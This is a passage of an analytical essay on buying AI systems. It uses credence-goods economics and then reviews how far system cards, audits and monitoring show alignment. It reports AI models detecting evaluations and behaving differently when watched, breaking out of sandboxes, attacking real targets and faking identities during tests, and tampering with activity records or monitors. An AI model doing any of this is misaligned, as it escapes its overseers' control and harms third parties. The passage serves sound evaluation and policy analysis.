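A single buyer can also push prices down, which may hurt careful developers. Suppose the ministry needs only one system. If it offers 30, a careless developer accepts and the ministry gains 10. If it offers 80, every developer will sell, and a system picked at random brings an average gain of $(40 + 60s) - 80$, where $s$ is the share of careful developers. That is more than 10 only if $s$ is above five sixths. When $s$ is between two thirds and five sixths, the ministry would gain on average by offering 80, but it gains more by offering 30.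 In a tender that goes to the lowest bidder, a careless developer can win whatever the value of $s$, because it can bid below 80.

The ministry can avoid this by requiring the extra alignment work in the contract and paying for it, to the extent that records and inspectors can show the developer did it.

A government can also do its own evaluations. Under the Orange Book, an American standard for secure computers, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. Under a later European scheme, vendors paid for their evaluations, which, Anderson argues, encouraged them to look for the most lenient evaluator. He saw many faults in the Orange Book but thought it was right to have the government do the evaluations.

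The small number of developers also matters. Creane and Jeitschko describe a market with ten sellers. Five make a good product at a cost of 2.20, and five make a poor one at a cost of 1.50. Buyers can't tell the two apart and pay 2.25, which is just enough for the good sellers. An eleventh seller would add supply and lower the price to about 2.03, so the good sellers would leave. The price would then fall to 1.50 or less, and the newcomer could not recover even a small cost of entry. A newcomer who foresees this stays out, so the good sellers stay and the original ten continue to earn unusually high profits.

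Healthy profits could keep careful AI developers in business in the same way, even if buyers still cannot judge quality. The comparison is limited, though, because the cost of training is a simpler explanation for why there are so few leading developers, and because luck determines quality in Creane and Jeitschko's model, so a seller cannot save money by taking less care.

Direct evidence that careful AI developers leave the market is hard to find. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US government's health IT office, examines whether hospitals face a lemons market in software that makes predictions about patients. It lists three signs of such a market: hospitals buy bad models, hospitals refuse to buy any, and makers of good models give up. The office sees a great many companies entering and leaving this market but does not show that the better ones are leaving.

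### Alignment work that improves the product

The worked example treats alignment work as invisible to customers and purely a cost to the developer, but much of it is useful to customers in ways they notice. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes greater alignment as making models more usable, which leads more people to adopt them and give them more kinds of tasks.

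Suppose the extra 50 of effort has two parts. Thirty goes on behaviour that the ministry notices in its trials, such as following complicated instructions, and adds 35 in value. Twenty goes on how the system behaves in a crisis and adds 25. The developer does the noticeable work because the ministry will pay for it, and skips the rest. The ministry gets a system worth 75 that cost 60, so the gain is 15. That is more than the 10 from a merely obedient system, but less than the possible 20 because the developer skipped the work that the ministry most needs in a crisis.

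The case of GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to both sides of this argument. Ordinary customers would dislike a model that deceives them or acts without permission, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to care about these faults. But Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected the model to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at completing tasks without human help. Greater usefulness evidently did not make the model honest enough.

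A developer may do too little alignment work even when everyone can see that it improves the product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. In this model, safety work never makes the system less useful, and the businesses know how much accidents cost them. The supplier may still invest too little because it pays for the work before negotiating its fee, so its customers keep part of the benefit. With the numbers used here, a developer that spends 50 to add a visible 60 and splits that 60 equally with the ministry loses 20. A ministry can prevent this by agreeing on the payment in advance. Tsoy's model covers minor, frequent errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it applies better to the visible part of alignment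 work than to behaviour in a crisis.

Careful work also takes time, even when it improves the product. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns, days after its rival Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. Alignment work therefore puts the developer at a disadvantage even when customers like the result, although a smaller one than if they noticed no improvement.

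Akerlof's prediction that good sellers leave is thus the least secure part of the argument for AI. It requires that developers know how good their systems are and that the ministry cannot tell the good systems from the bad, and even then a few profitable companies might stay. The lack of reward for hidden effort is a more robust problem. It arises whether or not developers know if their systems are aligned, it affects one large buyer as well as many small ones, and it remains for any work that customers do not notice. A careful developer may stay in the market but take less care, which a ministry would find much harder to detect than a departure.

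## What keeps sellers of credence goods honest, and whether it works for AI

Mechanics and doctors can also take less care without most customers noticing, and economists have studied what stops them. A ministry buying AI could copy most of these safeguards, but some depend on conditions it may lack.

### Three kinds of mistreatment

Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways an expert can mistreat a customer. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, a review of later research, illustrate them with a leaking cooler in a car. Undertreatment is replacing only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, so the leak soon returns. Overtreatment is replacing the cooler when a new gasket would have been enough. Overcharging is charging for a new cooler after replacing only the gasket.

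An AI developer undertreats a ministry if it does too little alignment work for the powers the system will have. It overtreats the ministry if it adds restrictions that don't make the system safer, such as requiring officers to confirm routine supply orders. It overcharges if it bills for 1,000 hours of testing but does only 200.

Overcharging for car repairs at first only moves money from the customer to the mechanic. With AI it could do more harm, because a ministry that believes the missing 800 hours were worked may give the system wider permissions.

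### When the market protects buyers

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers will serve buyers honestly under three assumptions. Customers must be equally likely to need the expensive service and must value a successful repair equally. Whoever diagnoses the problem must also fix it. There must also be either liability or verifiability. Liability means that a seller cannot provide the cheap service to a customer who needs the expensive one. Verifiability means that a seller cannot charge for the expensive service after providing the cheap one.

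Suppose customers need the high-quality service half the time. A sufficient service is worth 10 to them, and an insufficient one is worth nothing. The low-quality service costs the seller 2 and the high-quality one costs 6. Under liability, the seller can charge everyone 8 and provide whichever service each customer needs, at an average cost of 4. Unnecessary work would raise the seller's costs but not the price, so the seller avoids it. Under verifiability, the seller can charge 6 for the low-quality service and 10 for the high-quality one. Both bring a profit of 4, so the seller has no reason to recommend the wrong one. The model assumes that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating is honest.

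A ministry that commissions a system meets the condition about diagnosis and treatment, since finding out how much alignment work a model needs and doing that work both require access to the model. But an AI developer's customers differ, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a seller with market power may then serve its most profitable customers well and give the others too much or too little treatment. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses might fit its alignment work to their needs, which don't include military use.

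### The experiment of 2011

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 students, using the same costs and values. The students played in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds. In each round, sellers posted a whole-number price from 1 to 11 for each service, and buyers decided whether to trade before anyone knew which service each buyer needed. A buyer or seller who did not trade received 1.6. The experiment had 16 versions, one for each combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. In the versions with liability, the computer made undertreatment impossible.

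Theory predicts no trade when both liability and verifiability are missing. The seller then earns most by always providing the low-quality service and charging the higher price, $p$. Since that service is enough only half the time, the buyer can expect

$$0.5 \times 10 - p = 5 - p.$$

The buyer trades only if this is at least 1.6, so $p$ can be at most 3. At that price the seller would earn $3 - 2 = 1$, less than the 1.6 from not trading. Both therefore stay out and receive 3.2 in total, although an honest trade would have created an average gain of 6.

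Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that trade can continue if buyers value a working repair highly enough, but sellers then always provide the cheap service. This seems the more likely outcome for AI, because a system that only appears obedient may be very useful to a ministry in ordinary times.

The students' results without reputation or competition were as follows. Efficiency is their gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. The undertreatment rate is a share of the buyers who needed the high-quality service, and the overcharging rate is a share of those who needed and received the low-quality one.

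| | Neither safeguard | Liability only | Verifiability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Average price paid | 7.08 | 7.77 | 6.44 | 7.46 |
| Buyers' average earnings per round | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

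Liability worked about as well as theory predicts, although buyers paid more for their protection. Verifiability made almost no difference. Without liability, buyers earned less than the 1.6 they would have received by never trading. Of them, 57 per cent traded in the round after a sufficient service, but only 32 per cent did in the round after undertreatment. A ministry that cannot see undertreatment would not have this reason to stop buying.

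Verifiability failed partly because of the prices sellers posted. Only about 4 per cent of the price pairs gave sellers the same profit on both services, and about 95 per cent made the low-quality service more profitable. The most common pair was 6 for the low-quality service and 8 for the high-quality one, which gave profits of 4 and 2 respectively.

Even when the two profits were equal, sellers overtreated 40 per cent of the buyers who needed only the low-quality service. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe later work that attributes this to sellers comparing their earnings with the buyers'. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 either way, but a buyer who needs the low-quality service gains 6 if the seller is honest and 2 if the seller overtreats. A seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can therefore overtreat to make their gains equal, without losing any profit.

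Dulleck and Kerschbamer had recommended asking the mechanic for the replaced part to make the repair verifiable. In 2011, they and Matthias Sutter noted the irony that their own experiment showed this could not work as a remedy.

With neither liability nor verifiability, 27 per cent of sellers still provided the right service in all 16 rounds, and with verifiability alone 16 per cent did. At prices of 6 and 8, an honest seller with neither safeguard gave up 4 in profit each time a buyer needed the high-quality service.

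### Adding reputation and competition

In the versions with reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Without liability or verifiability, this raised the rate of trade from 45 to 63 per cent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent. Undertreatment hardly changed, at 56 per cent. Only sellers earned more. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that buyers can become too trusting when sellers have a chance to build a reputation.

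In the versions with competition, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller. With neither safeguard, trade rose to 73 per cent and the average price fell from 7.08 to 5.35. Undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Where liability applied, competition more than doubled buyers' earnings, to 4.56, but left sellers with less than the 1.6 they could have earned by staying out.

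In the experiment, the best result without liability came from combining verifiability, reputation and competition, which raised efficiency to 46 per cent. A ministry that cannot rely on liability could try the same combination. It reduced undertreatment in the experiment, but 36 per cent of the buyers who needed the high-quality service still did not get it.

### Evidence from real markets

Students playing for an average of 14 euros may behave differently from companies, so evidence from real markets is useful. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that when the economist Henry Schneider arranged undercover visits to garages, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Some visitors said they were new in town and wanted a reliable garage, while others said they were about to leave. Garages charged the newcomers about 37 per cent less on average for the diagnosis, but did not give them better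 repairs. Schneider's explanation is that customers can see the fee more easily than the quality of the work.

Evidence on whether competition keeps sellers honest is mixed. German garages with more rivals within 10 kilometres cheated less. In Switzerland, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. The number of other dentists nearby did not affect whether they recommended it.

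Other field experiments suggest problems for a government buyer. Austrian computer repair shops charged over 80 per cent more when they knew an insurer would pay. Officials also spend other people's money, so a developer might expect them to look less closely at the bill. In Germany, computer repair shops charged customers who offered a wrong guess about the fault twice as much as those who offered none. A correct guess did not lower the price. A ministry with mistaken ideas about what makes AI safe might similarly pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

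### Liability when the developer cannot pay

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call liability a potentially powerful remedy where people can observe and verify whether a service succeeded. They note that it does not carry over to goods like organic food, where success is almost by definition unobservable. Alignment on the strict definition is closer to organic food, so liability, the safeguard that worked best in the experiment, is also hard to apply to alignment.

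A crisis might reveal that a system was misaligned, but the developer might then be unable to pay for the damage. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why this weakens liability in advance. A person with \$30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of \$100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of \$30,000, because \$30,000 is all there is to lose. Let $x$ be the cost of taking care, $p(x)$ the probability of an accident, $\ell$ the loss and $y$ the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

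$$x + p(x)\,\ell,$$

but a company that is indifferent to risk and has assets smaller than the loss minimises

$$x + p(x)\,y.$$

Suppose \$500 million of alignment work would lower the probability of a \$1 trillion disaster from 0.6 to 0.5 per cent. The work is worth \$1 billion to society. But a developer that must pay for any accident can lose no more than its assets. If those are \$100 billion, the work reduces its expected penalty by only \$100 million, so the developer skips it.

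A negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it took too little care, can do better. The developer in the example would escape liability by doing the work, and so avoid an expected penalty of \$600 million (0.6 per cent of \$100 billion), which is more than the work costs. Shavell shows that negligence rules have this advantage in general. However, a court would have to decide how much alignment work was enough, and perhaps nobody knows.

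Liability also requires a court that can enforce it. If the system helps an enemy win a war or takes control itself, nobody may be able to make the developer pay, which has the same effect as setting $y$ to zero. Even after a lesser disaster, a government that depends on the developer might rescue it instead of letting it go bankrupt.

Liability is more promising for smaller failures. Suppose the system sends forty trucks to the wrong depot and conceals the mistake, at a cost of \$2 million. The developer can afford that, and the contract can specify the penalty. If the work that prevents such concealment also makes the system more honest in a crisis, liability for small failures gives the state some protection against large ones.

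Proving who caused even a small failure can be difficult. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a repaired machine may break down later for reasons unrelated to the repair, and that an owner with a full guarantee has less reason to look after it. A developer could likewise blame the ministry for retraining the system or giving it too many permissions. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), people who use AI for legal help face further obstacles: providers often limit their liability by contract, many are young companies with little money, and users struggle to prove what went wrong. A ministry is better placed than those users because it has lawyers and can refuse such contract terms.

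### Whether insurance solves the problem

An insurer could cover losses that exceed the developer's assets and charge careless developers more. But a developer with few assets has little reason to buy full cover. In Shavell's example, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that a person with \$30,000 in assets would never have to bear, even without insurance.

The law could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that this tends to improve care if insurers can observe how much care is taken, and to weaken it if they cannot. The 1986 paper gives the example of a nuclear plant. An insurer can check fairly easily that the plant has installed a safety device, but if it cannot tell how well the plant trains its operators, insurance reduces the plant's reason to train them. Much alignment work is closer to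 operator training, because an insurer would find it hard to observe.

Trout (2025) argues for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could make the leading developers more careful, but only if governments design the requirement well. Under the proposal, a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up a captive, which is its own insurance company that covers no one else.

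Such an insurer would risk its own money, so it would have reason to examine developers more closely than a busy ministry might. It could also fund safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone because rivals would benefit. But it would still have to judge whether alignment work had succeeded, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt it too.

Insurance can reduce what people learn from failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and suppress investigation findings that might prove negligence. It reports evidence of this in cyber insurance, and suggests disclosure rules and anonymous reporting to a government database.

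### Paying for work the ministry can check

A ministry can use training records and test logs to guard against overcharging, but not against undertreatment. Even to catch overcharging, it needs staff who understand the records, just as a car owner needs to know an oil filter from an air filter to check a repair bill.

The ministry could also use the pricing rule from the model. If an aligned system costs 80 to supply and a merely obedient one 30, it could pay 90 for a system with documented alignment work and 40 for one without. The developer would earn 10 either way, so it would gain nothing by doing too little. To set such prices, the ministry has to know the developer's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge is a very strong assumption. In a race between developers, the ministry would also have to account for the lead a developer loses by taking an extra year, which does not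 appear in the developer's accounts.

Even so, verifiability might work better for a ministry than it did for the students. The ministry can set the prices itself, whereas most sellers in the experiment chose prices that rewarded undertreatment. A company may also care less than a student about whether its customer earns more than it does.

The ministry could also use staged payment, holding back part of the price and paying it only if the system causes no trouble for some years. It then doesn't have to sue a developer that may have no money. Suppose the extra alignment work costs the developer 50. If the work lowers the probability of a visible failure in that period by 50 percentage points, holding back 100 is enough to make it worthwhile. If it lowers that probability by only 5 points, the ministry would have to hold back 1,000, far more than the price of the system. Staged payment therefore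 mainly rewards work that prevents common, visible failures. A developer whose system misbehaves only in a crisis would collect every instalment until one occurred.

The ministry could also falsely report a failure to save money, especially if the evidence is secret. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model in which the buyer divides the work between two sellers and pays the second one more when the first fails. The total payment stays the same, so the buyer gains nothing by lying. The ministry could do the same with a second developer, but that developer would then profit from the first one's failures.

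### Reputation and developers' own motives

Reputation works best when customers find out how well a seller served them. Dulleck and colleagues report that it had a much larger effect in earlier experiments, where buyers always detected cheating, than in their own. A ministry would detect even less than the student buyers in their experiment, who learned after each round whether the service had been sufficient.

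A developer's other customers could provide some of the missing feedback. If businesses find that a model deceives them, the ministry can hear about it and buy elsewhere. But this doesn't help with faults that appear only in a war.

Concern for reputation can also make an expert less honest. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a mechanic who happened to replace the engine in each of the last two cars. If the next car also needs a new engine, the mechanic may avoid replacing it for fear of seeming to replace every engine. A developer that has twice told a ministry that its system needs another year may likewise hesitate to say so a third time, even if it is true.

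Some developers may do the work because they think it is right or because they fear the system themselves. The honesty of some students supports this hope, and so does another experiment in the review, where sellers who had made a non-binding promise were less likely to cheat. A developer's public promises about safety could have a similar effect.

However, some theoretical models in the review suggest that honest sellers can make selfish ones behave worse. When some sellers are honest, customers are more willing to accept advice, which lets a selfish seller charge more for the wrong treatment.

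### Competition for a ministry's contract

In the experiment, competition lowered prices but did not reliably improve hidden quality. In a later experiment in the review, sellers undertreated and overcharged more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed, partly because low prices made a good reputation less valuable. A ministry could therefore fix the price and let developers compete on quality.

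The best theoretical case for relying on competition when quality is partly hidden comes from Wolitzky (2026), *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*. In the model, each seller chooses a quality, the buyer sees an imperfect sign of it, and higher quality costs more to produce. A single seller would cut quality if the buyer always bought. With several sellers, the buyer can choose the one with the best sign, so a seller that cuts quality is more likely to lose the sale. Adding sellers therefore leads either to more trade or to higher quality.

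The model leaves out fixed costs, which Wolitzky says would work against this effect. Much of a developer's spending on alignment research is a fixed cost, because it doesn't depend on how many systems the developer sells. With more competitors, each developer can expect fewer sales to spread that cost over. Wolitzky also suggests that a buyer may have more reason to produce the good itself when there are few sellers, which for a state would mean a government laboratory.

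The benefit of competition also depends on how reliable the signs of quality are. In Wolitzky's model, if they are too unreliable, there is no trade, however many sellers there are. Suppose an aligned system is worth 200 to the ministry, a misaligned one is worth nothing, and the price is 100. A developer can make its system aligned with probability $q$ at a cost of $30 + 80q^3$. The ministry needs $q$ to be at least 0.5 to break even. At 0.5, the developer's cost is 40 and its profit is 60, and raising $q$ by one percentage point would cost it about 0.6, or 1 per cent of its profit.

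The developer will make that effort only if it raises the chance of winning the contract by more than 1 per cent. Say the ministry buys only after seeing the most convincing test result possible, and that this result is $r$ times as likely from an aligned system as from a misaligned one. The extra percentage point then raises the chance of such a result by

$$\frac{2(r - 1)}{r + 1} \text{ per cent},$$

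which is more than 1 per cent only if $r$ is greater than 3. For the two companies whose systems behaved identically throughout the ministry's trials, $r$ is 1, and inviting more bidders would not give either of them a reason to do the extra work.

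## What present tests can tell a buyer about alignment

The likelihood ratio $r$ is the probability of a test result if the system is aligned, divided by its probability if the system is not. It determines how far the result should change a ministry's mind.

Suppose a ministry puts the chance that a system is aligned at 80 per cent, which is odds of 4 to 1. It runs a test that 99 per cent of aligned systems pass, but 90 per cent of misaligned systems pass it too. The likelihood ratio of a pass is

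$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} = \frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1.$$

If the system passes, the ministry multiplies its odds that the system is aligned by this ratio. The odds rise from 4:1 to 4.4:1, a probability of about 0.81. If only 10 per cent of misaligned systems passed the test, the ratio would be 9.9, and a pass would raise the probability to 0.975.

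A failure can be informative even when a pass is not. On the first test, a misaligned system is ten times as likely to fail as an aligned one, so a failure would cut the probability that the system is aligned from 0.8 to about 0.29. But the ministry would see a failure less than 3 per cent of the time.

To know the ratio, the ministry has to know how often misaligned systems pass. Nobody has a large collection of systems known to be misaligned to measure this with, so testers have to guess. Much of the disagreement about what tests prove is about this guess.

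### Why fifty passes may count as one

Suppose the system passes fifty tests like the first one. If each pass were independent evidence, the ratios would multiply to $1.1^{50} \approx 117$, and the probability of alignment would rise to 0.998.

But misaligned systems might pass because they recognise this type of test, and then they would recognise the other forty-nine as well. If the same systems pass every time, the ratio for the whole series is still 1.1 and the probability is still 0.81. More tests help only if a misaligned system that passes one might fail another.

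A clean record in service has a similar limit. Suppose a system carries out $n$ orders without a failure, and each order independently has the same chance $p$ of going wrong. The probability of such a record is $(1 - p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When a system carries out $n$ orders without a failure, statisticians use $3/n$ as a 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate. After 10,000 orders without a failure, the ministry can be fairly confident that the system fails on no more than 3 orders in 10,000.

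This bound holds only for orders like those the system has already carried out. If 20 of the 10,000 orders were drills that resembled a crisis, the bound for a crisis is about $3/20$, or 15 per cent, and that assumes the system mistook the drills for real crises. If there were no such drills, the record puts no bound on how often the system would fail in a crisis.

### Behavioural tests and system cards

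A behavioural test puts a system in a situation and records what it does. Buyers mostly learn about such tests from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what they found.

One of the best recent results comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. The company put its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a system can reach. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. A ministry choosing between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would have good reason to consider these numbers.

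The card covers much more than sandboxes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the card's tests of honesty, of behaviour on impossible tasks, and of whether the model tries to protect its goals from retraining. The variety helps because a system that passes one test by luck or pretence might fail another.

But the developer chooses most of the tests, and outside testing can be narrow. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but assessed the model's ability to do AI research rather than its alignment. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

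### When the system suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 per cent of cases, the pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute published its findings in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), mentions a more explicit case, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

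A simple calculation shows why this limits what the sandbox result can prove. Imagine a model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and misbehaves in a fraction $u$ of the cases in which it does not. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

$$0.04u.$$

Even if this model misbehaved every time it did not suspect a test, testers would see a rate of only 4 per cent. An observed rate of 3.1 per cent would correspond to a $u$ of about 0.78, so a model that misbehaved in more than three quarters of unsuspected cases could produce the same headline figure as one that almost never misbehaved.

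This is a worst case, and there are reasons to think the truth is milder. The two figures come from different tests by different organisations. A system can also consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, or behaving differently as a result.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a narrower measure from Anthropic's own card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readouts showed a link between the model's suspicion that it was being tested and a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 per cent of transcripts and Opus 5.5 on 36 per cent.

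If the 43 per cent applied to the sandbox test too, and all the misbehaviour fell in the other 57 per cent of scenarios, the rate in those scenarios would be about 5.4 per cent, still far below the 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5's result also helps Anthropic's case, because it did almost equally well in the sandbox even though its suspicions affected its choices less often.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better to look good, or worse because it thinks no real person can get hurt. If the second effect is stronger, 3.1 per cent is too high an estimate of what the model would do in real use.

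Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they noticed the evaluation. An experiment that made a model more or less suspicious that it was being tested, and compared its behaviour, would help to distinguish these explanations, and a ministry could reasonably ask a developer for one.

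The problem extends beyond one company. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are in a test, and that unrealistic data and tool responses can give a test away. A ministry may be able to build a more convincing exercise than a developer could, because it holds real plans, supply records and messages, but it would have to be willing to put that material into a test.

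### When tests reached the real world

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic published another kind of evidence, from tests that turned out to have real consequences. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment, and the model could reach the internet. The tests accidentally came to resemble the road test that Karnofsky thinks exposed Volkswagen.

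Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realised that they were real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

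Nobody noticed the incidents as they happened. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

UK AISI found a further incident in its own testing, for which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities to submit malicious code during the July evaluation. The institute published its report within weeks, on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, counts nine of 43 runs in which the model overstepped the evaluation's limits in ways that affected real people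 or organisations.

Nine out of 43 is about 21 per cent. Such behaviour would have looked extremely rare in an average over hundreds of millions of transcripts, although the comparison is rough because those transcripts come from many models and tasks. The average was a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do with a hard task, an open connection and no safeguards.

The tests before release had also been poor predictors of the model's behavior. Anthropic judged in its June system card that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, but later acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. A buyer who read the June card could not have known that this kind of test was missing.

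These incidents are only partial evidence about the ministry's crisis. Anthropic found that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, but it found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide what they had done. A system that slants its reports to widen its own access would be more worrying, and a search of transcripts might be less likely to find it.

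The incidents also made realistic testing harder. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only after tightening controls on internet access (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The controls protect bystanders, but they probably also make tests less like the outside world and give testers fewer chances to see what a system would do there.

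### Looking for a flaw that somebody planted

Researchers have no supply of systems known to be misaligned, but they can make some. In a planted-flaw audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to find out what it is. The audit measures how often investigators fail to detect a misaligned system, which is the number missing from the likelihood ratio.

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth failed, and it could only send the model questions and read the replies.

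A ministry that uses a system over an ordinary commercial connection is in the same position as the fourth team. It could bargain for more access, but it would then need people who knew how to use it.

Four teams are also too few to establish an escape rate. If they are a fair sample, one escape in four gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 81 per cent. On the generous assumption that an aligned system always gets a clean result, the likelihood ratio of a clean result could be anywhere from about 1.2, which is almost no evidence of alignment, to more than 100. The uncertainty is greater still for other models, because all four teams studied the same one.

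More audits would narrow the range only for planted flaws. Researchers can plant only the objectives they think of, using training methods they understand. A flaw that arose by accident might be easier to find if it is crude, or harder if it has no single origin in the training data. Nobody can say which until investigators have found some accidental flaws and compared them with planted ones.

### Reading a system's workings and its reasoning

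Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model while it works. Their methods helped the successful audit teams, and the 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 came from readouts of the model's internal activity. Such readouts are perhaps the most useful thing interpretability offers a buyer at present, because they can reveal that a model suspects a test when it does not say so, which a purely behavioural test would miss.

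Readings of a model's internal state are still weak evidence. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that they "weakly suggested" a mismatch in places between the model's statements and its internal state. A clear finding of this kind would be strong evidence, but the absence of one proves much less, because a tool can find only the patterns that researchers have learned to recognise.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives testers something easier to read. Reading it has exposed serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to alter records of their own activity or weaken the monitoring of their work, and 凤凰网 reports that their reasoning remained transparent when they did. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully manipulated that reasoning.

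What a model writes can still mislead people who take it at face value. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September, Anthropic had compared the reasoning with the model's actions, rerun parts of the transcripts and changed its mind. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. A ministry with less time and fewer specialists might have accepted the July explanation and stopped there.

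A model may also reason without writing its reasoning down. UK AISI estimated how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models the institute had tested before. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

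The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. Misleading a ministry through a whole campaign might well need long reasoning, but leaving one fact out of one report would not.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It helps a buyer because it must show how the separate pieces of evidence fit together, so a critic can attack a particular step.

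Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to produce misalignment, the training these models received, and the results of the company's alignment assessment. The report also makes claims about misalignment that shows only in certain situations, and about whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the earlier claims were wrong.

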